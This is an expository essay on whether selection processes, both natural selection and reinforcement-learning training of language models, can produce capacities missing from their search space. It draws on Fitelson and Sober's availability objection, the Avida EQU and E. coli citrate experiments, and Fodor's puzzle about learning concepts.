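# Whether training by selection can produce capacities that are missing from the search space

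## The argument from selection to reliable thinking, and the objection to it

According to the argument from natural selection in philosophy, evolution should produce accurate thinkers over many generations, because creatures with true beliefs about food, predators and rivals tend to leave more offspring than creatures with false ones. The same reasoning carries over to artificial intelligence, where engineers reward a system for correct answers and expect it to reason correctly by the end of training. The availability objection to both versions is that selection can favour a trait only once some individual has it, so the usefulness of accurate thinking does not guarantee that an accurate thinker will ever appear.

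### The argument from natural selection

Boucher (2020) writes in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* that, until fairly recently, the usual view among philosophers who took evolution seriously was that natural selection more or less guaranteed the truth of our everyday beliefs. Boucher cites W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett as examples.

A critic wrote out the steps. Dennett had asked whether we could attribute beliefs and desires to thoroughly exotic creatures on another planet, which on his view means treating them as rational. He answered that we could, provided we had reason to think natural selection had been at work there. He did not explain in any detail why selection would be enough. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, worked Dennett's hints up into an argument:

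1. Natural selection favours inferential strategies that generally yield true beliefs, because true beliefs help an organism cope with its environment better than false ones do.
2. An inferential strategy that generally yields true beliefs is a rational strategy.
3. Therefore natural selection favours rational inferential strategies.

An inferential strategy here is any settled way of getting from evidence to belief. In the argument, the Martians use rational strategies because they are the product of a long process of selection, and we do too for the same reason. The step from "selection favours it" to "we use it" is not numbered separately in the list. Stich includes it in the gloss on premise 1 and again in the conclusion about Martians and humans, and it is easy to miss.

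If the argument from natural selection worked, it would settle a dispute in psychology without an experiment. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-hidden cards and asked which ones they must uncover to find out whether a simple rule held, of the form "if there is this on the left, there is that on the right". In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. Anyone who accepts the argument has to say that the psychologists misread such results, since millions of years of selection could not have left us systematically bad at inference. They could point to another experiment, in which the rule was about sealed envelopes and postage stamps and 22 of 24 subjects answered correctly. Perhaps most people can test a conditional rule but the abstract wording fails to bring out the ability, or perhaps they are good at checking envelopes and nothing more general. The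 scores alone can't show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty arises whenever somebody reports that a capacity is missing.

### The counterpart for machines

Understanding how the argument applies to language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, requires a rough idea of how engineers train them.

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, which is called sampling. Because the draws are random, a model with fixed weights can give many different answers to the same question, some common and some extremely rare.

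The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives enormous quantities of human text and has to predict each next fragment. A formula scores each prediction with an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that in fact came next. Had the model given that fragment a probability of one half, the error is about 0.7; had it given one in a hundred, about 4.6. Gradient descent then changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that most reduces the error. For a single weight *w* and error *L*, the rule is

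new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After very many such steps the result is a base model.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and uses a different kind of feedback. The model samples several answers to a problem, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. When an automatic check marks the answers right or wrong, as it can for much of mathematics and programming, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the answers all come from the model itself, there is no correct answer to reward if none of its samples is right.

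The argument for machines parallels the one for Martians. Training favours weights that yield correct answers, and weights that yield correct answers across a wide range of problems amount to good reasoning, so a model with enough training reasons well. The machine version looks stronger in one respect, because an engineer can grade the answers directly, whereas evolution rewards true beliefs only through survival and reproduction. But it still relies on the unnumbered step from the claim that training would reward a capacity to the conclusion that the trained model has it.

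### The availability objection

There is a clear account of what is wrong with that move in a reply to the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga had attacked evolutionary naturalism, the view that human minds evolved and that there is no God. He argued that if this view is true, our ways of forming beliefs are probably unreliable, because false beliefs can produce the same useful behaviour as true ones. A man who thinks "that is a witch-tree" will act just as sensibly around it as a man who thinks "that is a tree", so the two beliefs are equally fit and selection cannot favour either one.

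Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, replied that the probability that a trait evolves depends on its availability as well as its fitness, and that Plantinga had left out availability. Zebras do not fight off lions with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one, not because machine guns would have served them worse than running away. Selection works only on the variants that actually occur, but Plantinga had in effect let it range over every variant he could conceive of. To make his case, he would have to show that systems of witch-beliefs were actually available among our ancestors, and Fitelson and Sober saw no reason to think he could.

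They aimed their reply at Plantinga, who doubted that unguided evolution would produce reliable minds, but it applies equally to someone who says that reliable reasoning must have evolved because it would have been advantageous. Both make the mistake of choosing a conceivable variant that suits their conclusion and assuming that it was available for selection to act on.

A variant here is one of the alternatives that selection acts on: a heritable trait in an animal, a setting of a network's weights, or a single sampled answer. The search space is the set of variants a process could in principle reach. The availability objection has four steps.

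1. Selection acts only on differences among existing variants.
2. For some capacity, no variant that has it exists.
3. So selection cannot produce that capacity.
4. So "it would be rewarded" does not imply "it will appear".

Premise 1 is ordinary evolutionary biology. The textbook chapter *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* illustrates it with the biologist E. O. Wilson's suggestion that humans are xenophobic because selection favoured xenophobia. For that to be true, members of some past population must have differed in how xenophobic they were, the more xenophobic must have been fitter, and the difference must have been heritable. Critics often complain that there is no evidence of genes for the behaviour in question. This complaint is about whether the required variation was available, and it applies equally to "a gene for sound inference".

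Still, each step contains a word that someone could dispute, and most of the disagreement about the objection comes down to these words.

The objection depends on what "existing" means. If it means "existing at the start", premise 1 is false of evolution, since new variants arise along the way and selection acts on those too. Hands evolved, for example, although no early fish had one. If it means "existing at some point during the process", premise 1 is safe, but premise 2 becomes much harder to establish. It would have to be true that the capacity will not appear at any stage, in any descendant of any winner, and examining the first generation cannot show that. The objector has no argument unless "existing" means the same thing in both premises.

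"No variant" can mean that no setting of a network's weights would give it the capacity, that such a setting exists but training would never reach it, or that the model already produces the behaviour, but too rarely for it to appear during training. For example, if a model solves a certain problem once in a million attempts and training includes 64 attempts, the chance of seeing even one solution is about one in 15,600. Someone watching the training run would report that the model cannot solve the problem, even though it occasionally can.

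The argument also depends on what "selection" means. A cattle breeder selects by choosing which of the existing animals to keep. Reinforcement learning looks rather like this, because it samples several answers and scores each one. Gradient descent in pretraining looks less like it, because it calculates a direction and moves a single network instead of choosing among finished ones. If that is not selection, premise 1 does not cover pretraining, and the objection would need some other support there. Even biologists sometimes use the word for the sorting alone and sometimes for the whole process, including mutation. Step 3 is true but nearly trivial in the first sense, since sorting does not create what it sorts, while in the second sense it depends on what mutation can supply.

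The last step concerns strict implication, so one possible case of a useful capacity with no variant for selection to act on is enough to support the objection, and the zebra is such a case. But hardly anyone who relies on the argument from selection needs a strict implication. They need only the claim that a useful capacity will probably appear, and a single example is weak evidence against that. To challenge this weaker claim, the objector has to say something about how often useful capacities are unavailable, and which kinds.

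In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) used the conclusion of step 4 to criticize the argument about human reason, on the grounds that rational strategies might well benefit us without being the ones we have. This criticism is broader than the availability objection because it does not depend on why we might lack those strategies. A useful variant may never have arisen, or it may have arisen in a single animal and vanished by bad luck when that animal drowned. Proving that every useful way of reasoning had been available to our ancestors would therefore answer the availability objection but not Feldman's.

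A guarantee of reliable thinking is also harder to give the more subjects it has to cover. Fitelson and Sober recommend breaking the general claim that our minds are reliable into separate claims, one for each subject, because people may be very good at judging what is in front of them and poor at theoretical science. Suppose evolution made the right degree of reliability 99 per cent likely on each subject, independently of the rest. The chance of having the right degree on all of a hundred subjects would be about 37 per cent, and on all of five hundred, under 1 per cent. Fitelson and Sober use this arithmetic to show that even a good theory can give a low probability to a long conjunction, so the low figure should not count against evolution. The arithmetic is also a reason to be wary of the optimist's argument. Each capacity's availability has to be checked separately, and even with a strong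 case for each one, it can still be likely that at least one is missing.

### Whether the reward is for truth

Stich himself made a different criticism in 1985, denying that selection favours truth-yielding strategies. A rat that falls ill after a novel-tasting meal will avoid that taste from then on, and this may serve it well even if the food is usually harmless. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1990) criticised writers who hold that widespread irrationality is biologically impossible. On Boucher's reading, Stich claims in both works only that evolutionary theory cannot settle by itself whether reliable thinking evolves, not that it never or rarely does. Boucher reports that Stich also doubted, in the 1990 book, whether our ways of inferring are mainly a product of biological evolution rather than culture. If they are not, the variants that mattered may not have been genetic.

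Others have disputed the point about truth. Feldman thought that some of Stich's criticisms relied on unsubstantiated readings of the psychological experiments, though he agreed that selection need not favour mainly reliable strategies. *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, by Boudry and Vlerick, defends the link between true belief and fitness against Plantinga. But the availability objection does not depend on who is right. Even if every true belief brought a reward and every false one a penalty, it could still be that no creature in the population had a way of forming the true ones.

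The two objections are easy to confuse because they can predict the same failure. Stich retells a case of a toad that learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious species of millipede, yet keeps swallowing the metal pellets an experimenter rolls past it until it is too full to jump. One explanation is that selection never rewarded toads for telling pellets from prey, because there were no pellets in the ponds where they evolved. Another is that no toad has ever had the means to tell them apart, so no reward would have helped. The first is the better guess here. A breeder could test it by letting only the toads that swallowed the fewest pellets reproduce. If the toads differed from the outset and the difference was heritable, their descendants would swallow fewer pellets within a few generations. If all the toads swallowed pellets equally readily, the breeder would have no differences to select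 from and would have to wait for a mutation.

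## How natural selection comes by new variants

When a breeder keeps only the toads that swallow the fewest pellets, the first round of selection changes the proportions of variants in the pond but leaves each toad as it was. The first premise of the availability objection, that selection acts only on differences among existing variants, therefore holds for a single round. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries gave the point its best-known form early in the twentieth century, when he wrote that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but cannot explain their arrival.

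New variants arise through mutations, which are errors in copying hereditary material, and in sexual species also through the reshuffling of genes. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. But the toads a breeder keeps become the parents of next year's toads, and next year's mutations will occur in their genes. Cumulative selection repeats this process, so each round's new variants arise from the organisms selected in the round before. Without it, accurate thinking could have appeared among our ancestors only by luck, and selection could only have kept it once it had appeared. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether cumulative selection creates new traits or only filters them repeatedly.

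### Whether selection only filters

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks natural selection is a filter that explains the make-up of a population, but not why an individual has the traits it does. He compares it to a school that admits to one classroom only children who can read at a certain level. The admissions rule explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read. To explain that, we would have to look at the child's parents and teachers. Similarly, on Sober's view, the genes an individual inherited, the mutations it carries and the way it developed explain its traits.

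Karen Neander objected that this leaves out the effect of one round on the next, and she used a lottery to show how large that effect can be. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works through her example. The winning ticket has seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. A player who draws seven new numbers every time needs about 22 billion draws on average, but a player who keeps each number that matches and redraws only the others needs 210 on average, even in the slowest version of the game, where the numbers must be matched in a fixed order.

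In general, if the target has *L* places and the chance of a match at any one place is *p*, the average waiting times are

blind search: 1/*p*^*L*

cumulative search, in a fixed order: about *L*/*p*.

The length of the target is an exponent in the first formula but only a multiplier in the second. The biologist Richard Dawkins gives the example of a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Arthur calculates that, at one guess a second, blind search would take 10^25 years to open it and cumulative search about ten minutes.

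Natural selection can make a new combination of mutations more likely to arise by spreading one of them through the population. Suppose a trait requires two mutations, A and then B, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, in a species with a million births per generation. If A is useless and only one newborn in each generation inherits it, an animal with both mutations will appear about once in a million generations. If A is useful by itself and has spread to the whole population, about one such animal will be born every generation.

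Sober is right about each birth in this example. The animal with both mutations got A from its parent, and B was a copying error that would have been just as likely in that parent if A had been useless. Neander is right about the population, because A's usefulness is why there were a million parents in which the error could occur instead of one. The availability objection depends on facts about the population, since it is a claim about what a process will eventually produce. Selection in one generation changes what mutation is likely to produce in the next.

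But the lottery makes things easy for cumulative selection, because the player learns of every correct number and never loses one. Arthur shows that if correct places are lost too easily, the search becomes no better than blind guessing. He also points out that some routes may be closed. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string of letters is allowed. It takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL) if every string along the way has to be an English word, just as every animal along the way has to survive. For some pairs of words there may be no route at all.

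Neander's argument shows that cumulative selection can reach traits that a single round of selection never would, provided there are stepping stones. A stepping stone is an intermediate variant that is itself rewarded and is a short step from the wanted variant. One way to test how much the outcome depends on these variants is to run evolution with and without rewards for them.

### Evolution with and without intermediate rewards

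Researchers can switch such rewards off in a simulated population, but not in a natural one. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments with Avida, a software world in which short computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors, and compete for the processor time they need to keep copying.

Each program was a string of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. A program could increase its speed by reading strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct answer to a logic function. An answer with only 31 correct digits did not increase its speed. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 when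 both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function.

The researchers then varied only the rewards. When they rewarded all nine functions, doubling speed for the easiest and multiplying it by 32 for EQU, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did. They also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, including at least one under every regime. The evolution of EQU therefore depended on rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular one was indispensable.

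A shortage of mutations does not explain the 50 failures. Populations rewarded for EQU alone tested more distinct programs on average than the others, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and bred faster. EQU was also within the search space, since the same ancestor and the same kinds of mutation produced it 23 times. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of length 50, and without the simpler rewards, none of the populations evolved a program that performed EQU. Fifty runs can't show that they never would. If each run had a 6 per cent chance of success, all fifty would still fail about one time in twenty.

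Because the software recorded every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace how EQU arose. In the population they studied most closely, it appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor, when a single instruction changed. The program then had 60 instructions. EQU required 35 of them, and 22 of those 35 also contributed to simpler functions. Of the essential instructions that had evolved since the ancestor, all but one were in place before any program performed EQU, so looking at the final step alone would wrongly suggest that this complex ability came from nothing.

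The mutation just before it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever had that version. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program to perform EQU, EQU disappeared too. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation of this kind. A route to a new capacity can therefore include unrewarded steps, if they are few enough for a lineage to survive them by luck.

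Lenski and colleagues expected readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a target that could be built from useful parts. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this of complex features. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the experiment gives evidence both for and against the availability objection. It shows that selection can lead to a capacity that the ancestor lacked. But it also shows that rewarding the capacity itself may achieve little, since a 32-fold advantage for EQU had no effect in 50 populations where selection did not favour keeping its components. And the researchers chose the nine functions and scaled the rewards to their difficulty, which engineers can do when they train a machine but nobody does for bacteria.

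### Citrate and the long-term experiment

Lenski had also been running an experiment with real organisms. In 1988 his laboratory founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and researchers have kept them growing in flasks for decades. Every day they transfer a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid, which contains a little glucose as food and citrate as a chemical aid. Many bacteria can eat citrate, but *E. coli* cannot normally grow on it when oxygen is present. Every flask therefore held a large, unused supply of food from the first day, and any cell that could eat it would have had no competition for it.

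For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could use the citrate in its flask. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that a weak citrate user then evolved in one of the populations, just before generation 31,500. According to the science writer Zimmer, such cells made up half a per cent of the population at that point and 19 per cent within the next thousand generations, but had nearly vanished by generation 33,000. Shortly after that, a stronger version took over most of the flask and the population grew several-fold.

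The delay had two possible explanations. The trait might have required a single mutation so rare that it would take about that long to appear in any *E. coli*. Or it might have required earlier mutations that made the last step possible, and that this population had happened to accumulate. The laboratory could test which was right because it had frozen samples of every population every 500 generations and could revive them. If the trait needed only one very rare mutation, revived cells from any period should be equally likely to produce it.

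Blount's 2011 dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes three separate replays with the same result. One or more earlier mutations had raised the rate at which cells became citrate users.

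Those earlier mutations must have spread by chance or because they helped the bacteria on glucose, since a future benefit on citrate could not have made them spread. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was silent when oxygen was present. Using genome sequencing, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that the final step was a duplication of a stretch of DNA. It placed a copy of the gene next to a promoter, a switch that turns genes on, which was active when oxygen was present. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) reported important mutations in another gene, for the enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell, both before and after the trait appeared.

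This is an unusually clear case of a useful capacity that was unavailable for a long time. *E. coli* in one flask eventually evolved the ability to eat citrate in air, even though inspecting trillions of ancestral cells might have suggested that it never would. The large reward for eating citrate did not make the ability evolve soon, even in that flask.

### The challenge from direct selection

Another laboratory then obtained the trait in weeks. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the daily routine in Lenski's experiment had caused the delay. All the cells in his flasks could grow on glucose, so a cell with a weak ability to use citrate benefited from it only briefly, after the glucose ran out and before the next transfer. They gave their bacteria either citrate alone, or citrate with enough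 glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. In the second case they waited a week before each transfer, so citrate was the only food left for most of that time.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues isolated 46 independent citrate users, the fastest after only 12 generations. Some came from the strain that Lenski had started with. At citrate levels like those in the long-term experiment, 6 of 12 flasks of this strain produced citrate users within nine weeks. The mutations were of the same class as in Lenski's population, with extra copies of the transporter gene followed by the capture of a promoter. They concluded that the rarity of the original mutant was an artefact of the experimental conditions.

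They also offered an explanation for why those conditions were so unfavourable. Extra copies of the transporter gene reduce a cell's fitness on glucose, so cells that carry them become less common before the rarer promoter capture can happen. Lenski's strain also has a defect in a second transporter, which recovers a nutrient that cells lose as they take in citrate, so the strain needs an additional mutation to grow well on citrate. They estimated that without selection the necessary combination would occur in about one cell in 10^14.

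Blount and Lenski answered on Lenski's blog. The biology blog Sandwalk (2016) reports that the speed of the new results was one of the technical points they discussed. The figure of 12 generations can mislead because it counts only the growth after each transfer. The quickest of these mutants took 19 days to appear, which is still far less than 15 years, and the cells spent most of those 19 days hungry in an unchanged flask.

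In the same journal issue, a commentary by Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, asked whether the delay was an example of historical contingency or a consequence of intermittent selection. The results are compatible with both playing a part. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the ancestor was only a few mutations away from using citrate, and that steady selection for the first weak improvement brings those mutations together quickly, so 31,000 generations of preparation were not necessary under all conditions. But late clones did better than early ones in Blount's replays, which intermittent selection alone does not explain, so history made a difference under Lenski's feeding schedule. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after thirty years the trait had still evolved in only one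 of the twelve populations. They explain that the innovation depended on a population keeping its adaptive potential until competition subsided. This would make sense if early cells that used citrate poorly kept losing to rivals that were still getting better at using glucose.

The 2016 paper's most useful result for the availability objection comes from a control strain whose citrate transporter gene the researchers had deleted. This strain had the same food available and would have gained as much from using it, but it never produced a citrate user. A strain without the second transporter produced none until day 134, when a citrate user appeared in one flask, probably because some other transporter had taken over the job. Both strains lacked a gene and would have benefited from using citrate, but only the second turned out to have another way to use citrate, which nobody could have predicted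 from the deletion alone.

### Old traits in new uses

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also concluded that nothing new had evolved, since the bacteria already had both transporters and only began using them in new circumstances. That is right if novelty requires a new kind of gene. But growth on citrate in air is a heritable trait that the ancestors lacked, so it is a new variant in the sense that matters for selection. It arose through co-option, a common process in which a trait that selection favoured for one use supplies the material for another. Cells used the transporter without oxygen before they used it with oxygen, much as the instructions behind EQU had first been useful in simpler functions.

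Older adaptations can also make new ones easier to evolve without changing function themselves. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, give the example of blood vessels, which grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen. If each vessel had its own genetic instructions, a mutation for a larger muscle would be useless until a second mutation supplied the muscle with blood. Because the vessels adjust, the first mutation is enough. A single mutation can thus produce variants that would otherwise require mutations to coincide, and random genetic mutations have nonrandom effects on the body.

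The philosopher David Papineau has proposed that accurate thinking itself arose by co-option. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, he begins with two facts that seem hard to reconcile. Most people do badly on simple reasoning problems, yet human beings have sent people to the moon. In one problem, 1 per cent of people like you have a certain cancer. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of people without the cancer, and you test positive. Many people think they almost certainly have cancer, but the probability is about 9 per cent. Of a thousand such people, the ten with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it.

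Papineau argues that our talent for forming accurate beliefs, which he calls theoretical rationality, first arose as a by-product of two abilities that selection favoured for other reasons. These are understanding minds, both our own and other people's, and means-end thinking, which is working out what to do to get what we want. Roughly, a creature that understands that beliefs can be false, and that can choose means to an end, can make true belief one of its ends and look for methods that lead to it. For example, someone who doesn't find the 9 per cent answer intuitive can still learn to count out a thousand imaginary patients. Papineau thinks these two abilities are enough for a high level of theoretical rationality.

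He adds that accurate thinking brings advantages, so natural selection should encourage it once it exists, even if selection for accuracy did not first make it available. We may have some inborn inclination to seek the truth that evolved afterwards. This account agrees with the optimist about evolution that selection would favour accurate thinking for its advantages, but also with the objector that this does not explain where it came from.

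Papineau's proposal is a hypothesis about a history that nobody can rerun from frozen samples, and it has far less evidence behind it than the EQU and citrate results. But if it is even possible, it makes the objection's second premise, that no variant has the capacity, harder to defend in the case of human reason. A critic who finds no sign of "a gene for sound inference" in our ancestors has not shown that sound inference was out of reach, because its parts may have been there under other descriptions. This gives optimists little support, though, because a part can be present and still rarely be put to use. All twelve of Lenski's populations started with the transporter gene, but in thirty years only one used it to take in the citrate around it.

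## What it means for a capacity to be absent

For fifteen years, none of Lenski's bacterial populations could eat the citrate in their flasks, although they had a gene for taking it in. Whether they lacked the capacity depends on what "lacked" means. The second premise of the availability objection, that no variant has the capacity, is ambiguous in the same way. Philosophers and psychologists have faced this problem in a long dispute over whether children can learn new concepts, which began when the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can.

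### Fodor's argument

A concept, in this dispute, is what a person needs in order to think about a kind of thing. Someone with the concept DOG can have thoughts about dogs. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give the transcript of a symposium at which Fodor summarised the argument of his 1975 book, *The Language of Thought*:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses and confirming one of them.
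2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept in this way, because the learner would need that concept to state the hypothesis. (A primitive concept is one that is not built out of other concepts.)
3. Most concepts are primitive.
4. So people do not learn most of their concepts.

Fodor remarked that step 2 was nothing new, since Locke and Hume had thought it too obvious to discuss. Most of his critics attacked step 3. They held that everyday concepts are built from simpler ones, as BACHELOR seems to be built from UNMARRIED and MAN.

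At the symposium Fodor offered a version that does not need step 3. To learn BACHELOR, a child would have to confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man, which requires thinking about the property of being an unmarried man. But anyone who can think about that property already has the concept, even if she has never heard the word. So experience might teach her what the word means, but it could not give her the concept. Fodor did not conclude that all concepts are innate, because there may be ways to acquire a concept without learning it, much as a duckling imprints on its mother without weighing evidence about who she is.

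Fodor's argument is the availability objection applied to hypotheses instead of traits. Evidence favours some hypotheses over others, much as selection favours some animals over others, but it can only favour hypotheses the learner can frame. According to *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, a chapter on his earlier debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, Fodor's criticism was that Piaget had not explained where a child gets the concepts in her hypotheses. Fodor argued that the hypotheses had to be "readily available to the learner" before she could test them.

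The limit is easy to see in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*ⱼ) × P(*h*ⱼ)

Here P(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(*d* | *h*) is the probability of the evidence *d* if the hypothesis is true, and the sum runs over every hypothesis the learner has. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives the example of a friend, Elmo, who has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A holds one black, one red and two yellow, and bag B holds two yellow. Elmo is equally likely to use either bag. If he draws a yellow one, the probability that it came from bag B is two thirds. If he draws yellow twice more from the same bag, putting the jellybean back after each draw, the probability rises to about 89 per cent.

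Now suppose Elmo is really using a third bag, which the learner has never thought of, with nine yellow jellybeans and one red. At first the learner becomes increasingly confident that he is using bag B. Then a red one turns up, which could not have come from bag B, and the learner becomes certain of bag A. It stays certain even after a thousand more draws, though far more of them are yellow than bag A would explain, because the true hypothesis is not among those it sums over.

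### Latent and explicit hypotheses

Perfors agrees that no learner can get outside its hypothesis space, but she distinguishes the latent hypothesis space, which is everything the learner could ever represent, from the explicit hypothesis space, which is what it is actually considering. She compares a mind to an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. The typewriter can produce *The Tempest*, but not a painting by Vermeer or a poem in Russian. All the documents it could produce make up the latent space. The explicit space contains only those that somebody has actually typed, which are the only ones anyone can read, edit or burn.

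On this picture, a learner generates hypotheses, which brings them from the latent space into the explicit one, and then tests them. Neither step adds anything to the latent space, and Perfors argues that nothing could. If some rule explained how new hypotheses got into the latent space, it would also determine which ones could get in, and those would make up a larger latent space that had been fixed all along. If there were no such rule, new hypotheses would arrive at random, and hardly anyone would call that learning. She concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial". All our concepts are innate if this means only that our brains can represent them, but it doesn't follow that we have always been able to think with them.

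Fodor could reply that Perfors has granted his main claim, that learning never extends what a mind can represent. He could also ask how a hypothesis gets from the latent space into the explicit one. The learner cannot have tested it beforehand, so by his definition the learner has acquired it without learning it. Perfors answers that generating a hypothesis means manipulating simpler materials that need not be concepts themselves. For example, a program fitting a bell curve to data can get a new curve to test by changing the mean or width of an old one, without having the new curve in advance.

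By "have", Fodor seems to mean only that a learner is able to express something, but the owner of a typewriter is able to type *The Tempest* without having it. In the Avida experiments, EQU was expressible from the start, yet the populations rewarded for EQU alone never produced it. Fodor's argument limits what a learner can find but does little to predict what it will find within that limit. Perfors treats this as a separate question, which depends on where the search begins, how it proceeds and how long it takes.

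### Whether learning can add new primitives

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks the limit can change. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she argues that not all learning is hypothesis testing and that a new concept need not be a logical construction out of old ones. Her main example is how children learn to count.

According to Carey, infants have two ways of keeping track of quantity. One is an approximate sense of amount, which cannot distinguish ten things from eleven. The other is a memory for up to three individual objects, which has no symbol for their number. By the age of two, children also understand words like "a" and "some". None of these can represent exactly ten. Shortly after their second birthday, many children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. Over about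 the next year and a half, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four".

Carey is most interested in the next step. A child who counts three things notices that she ends on the word she already uses for sets of three. She matches the order of the words to the order of sets that grow by one, and infers that each word stands for one more than the word before. Carey calls this Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first memorises symbols that have almost no meaning apart from their relations to one another, then gives them meaning by matching them to things she already understands.

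In *Innate and Learned* (2014), the philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor against this account. He argues that analogy and bootstrapping presuppose the expressive power that Carey uses them to explain. The child has to understand the analogy, and it is hard to see how she could infer that the next word means one more unless she could already represent "next" and "one more". Rey also distinguishes possessing a concept, which requires only the potential to use it, from manifesting it, which means being able to use it now. Carey's evidence is about when children manifest concepts, and Rey doubts that it bears on which concepts they possess.

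Carey finds Rey's notion of possession harmless but empty, because even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas would agree that everybody who comes to use the concept QUARK had the potential to do so at birth. She thinks the mistake is to then imagine these potential concepts as a stock of alternatives already in the infant's mind. Her example is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later took that point for north. A bunting can therefore learn any of a huge number of star patterns without having a list of them in its head to choose from.

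Carey concedes, though, that learning to count might not increase expressive power. In 2012, Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model that learned to count to ten purely by testing combinations of what it started with, considering more than 11,000 hypotheses. But they had given it a powerful logical language and concepts for sets of one, two, three and four things. Nobody knows how much logic infants have. If they have enough to express arithmetic, Carey says she will withdraw her claim about expressive power but keep her account of how children learn to count. That account would still matter, because children reach the concept only after a year or more of preparation with a list of nearly meaningless words, even if it was expressible from birth.

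Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that bootstrapping can produce new primitive concepts, and add that other processes can too. They develop the idea in *Learning Matters* (2011), where they mainly object that Fodor treats hypothesis testing as the only kind of learning. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time can form the concept BLACK SWAN immediately, without first wondering whether it is the right concept for the bird. Nor do people learn telephone numbers by proposing candidates and testing them.

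Neither example involves a new primitive, since BLACK SWAN is made of BLACK and SWAN. To show how someone could acquire one, Margolis and Laurence describe a person who sees a zebra for the first time. She records its shape, stripes and way of moving, and links them to a new mental symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so if she learns that one of her "zebras" was a painted horse, she will stop calling it a zebra. The recorded features and this assumption together keep the symbol reliably connected to zebras, and on Fodor's own theory of meaning, a reliable connection of the right sort is what makes a symbol mean *zebra*. The symbol is not a combination of older concepts, and she never tested a hypothesis about what it means.

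Fodor had answered an earlier version of this proposal at the 2005 symposium. He granted that a person could acquire a concept this way but denied that she would have learned it. Many ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the curtain of heaven. That false theory connected them to stars well enough to let them think about stars, but it was hardly evidence for anything. Fodor said that real learning requires experience that supports what the learner comes to believe, and he predicted that any theory good enough to provide such support would already contain the concept.

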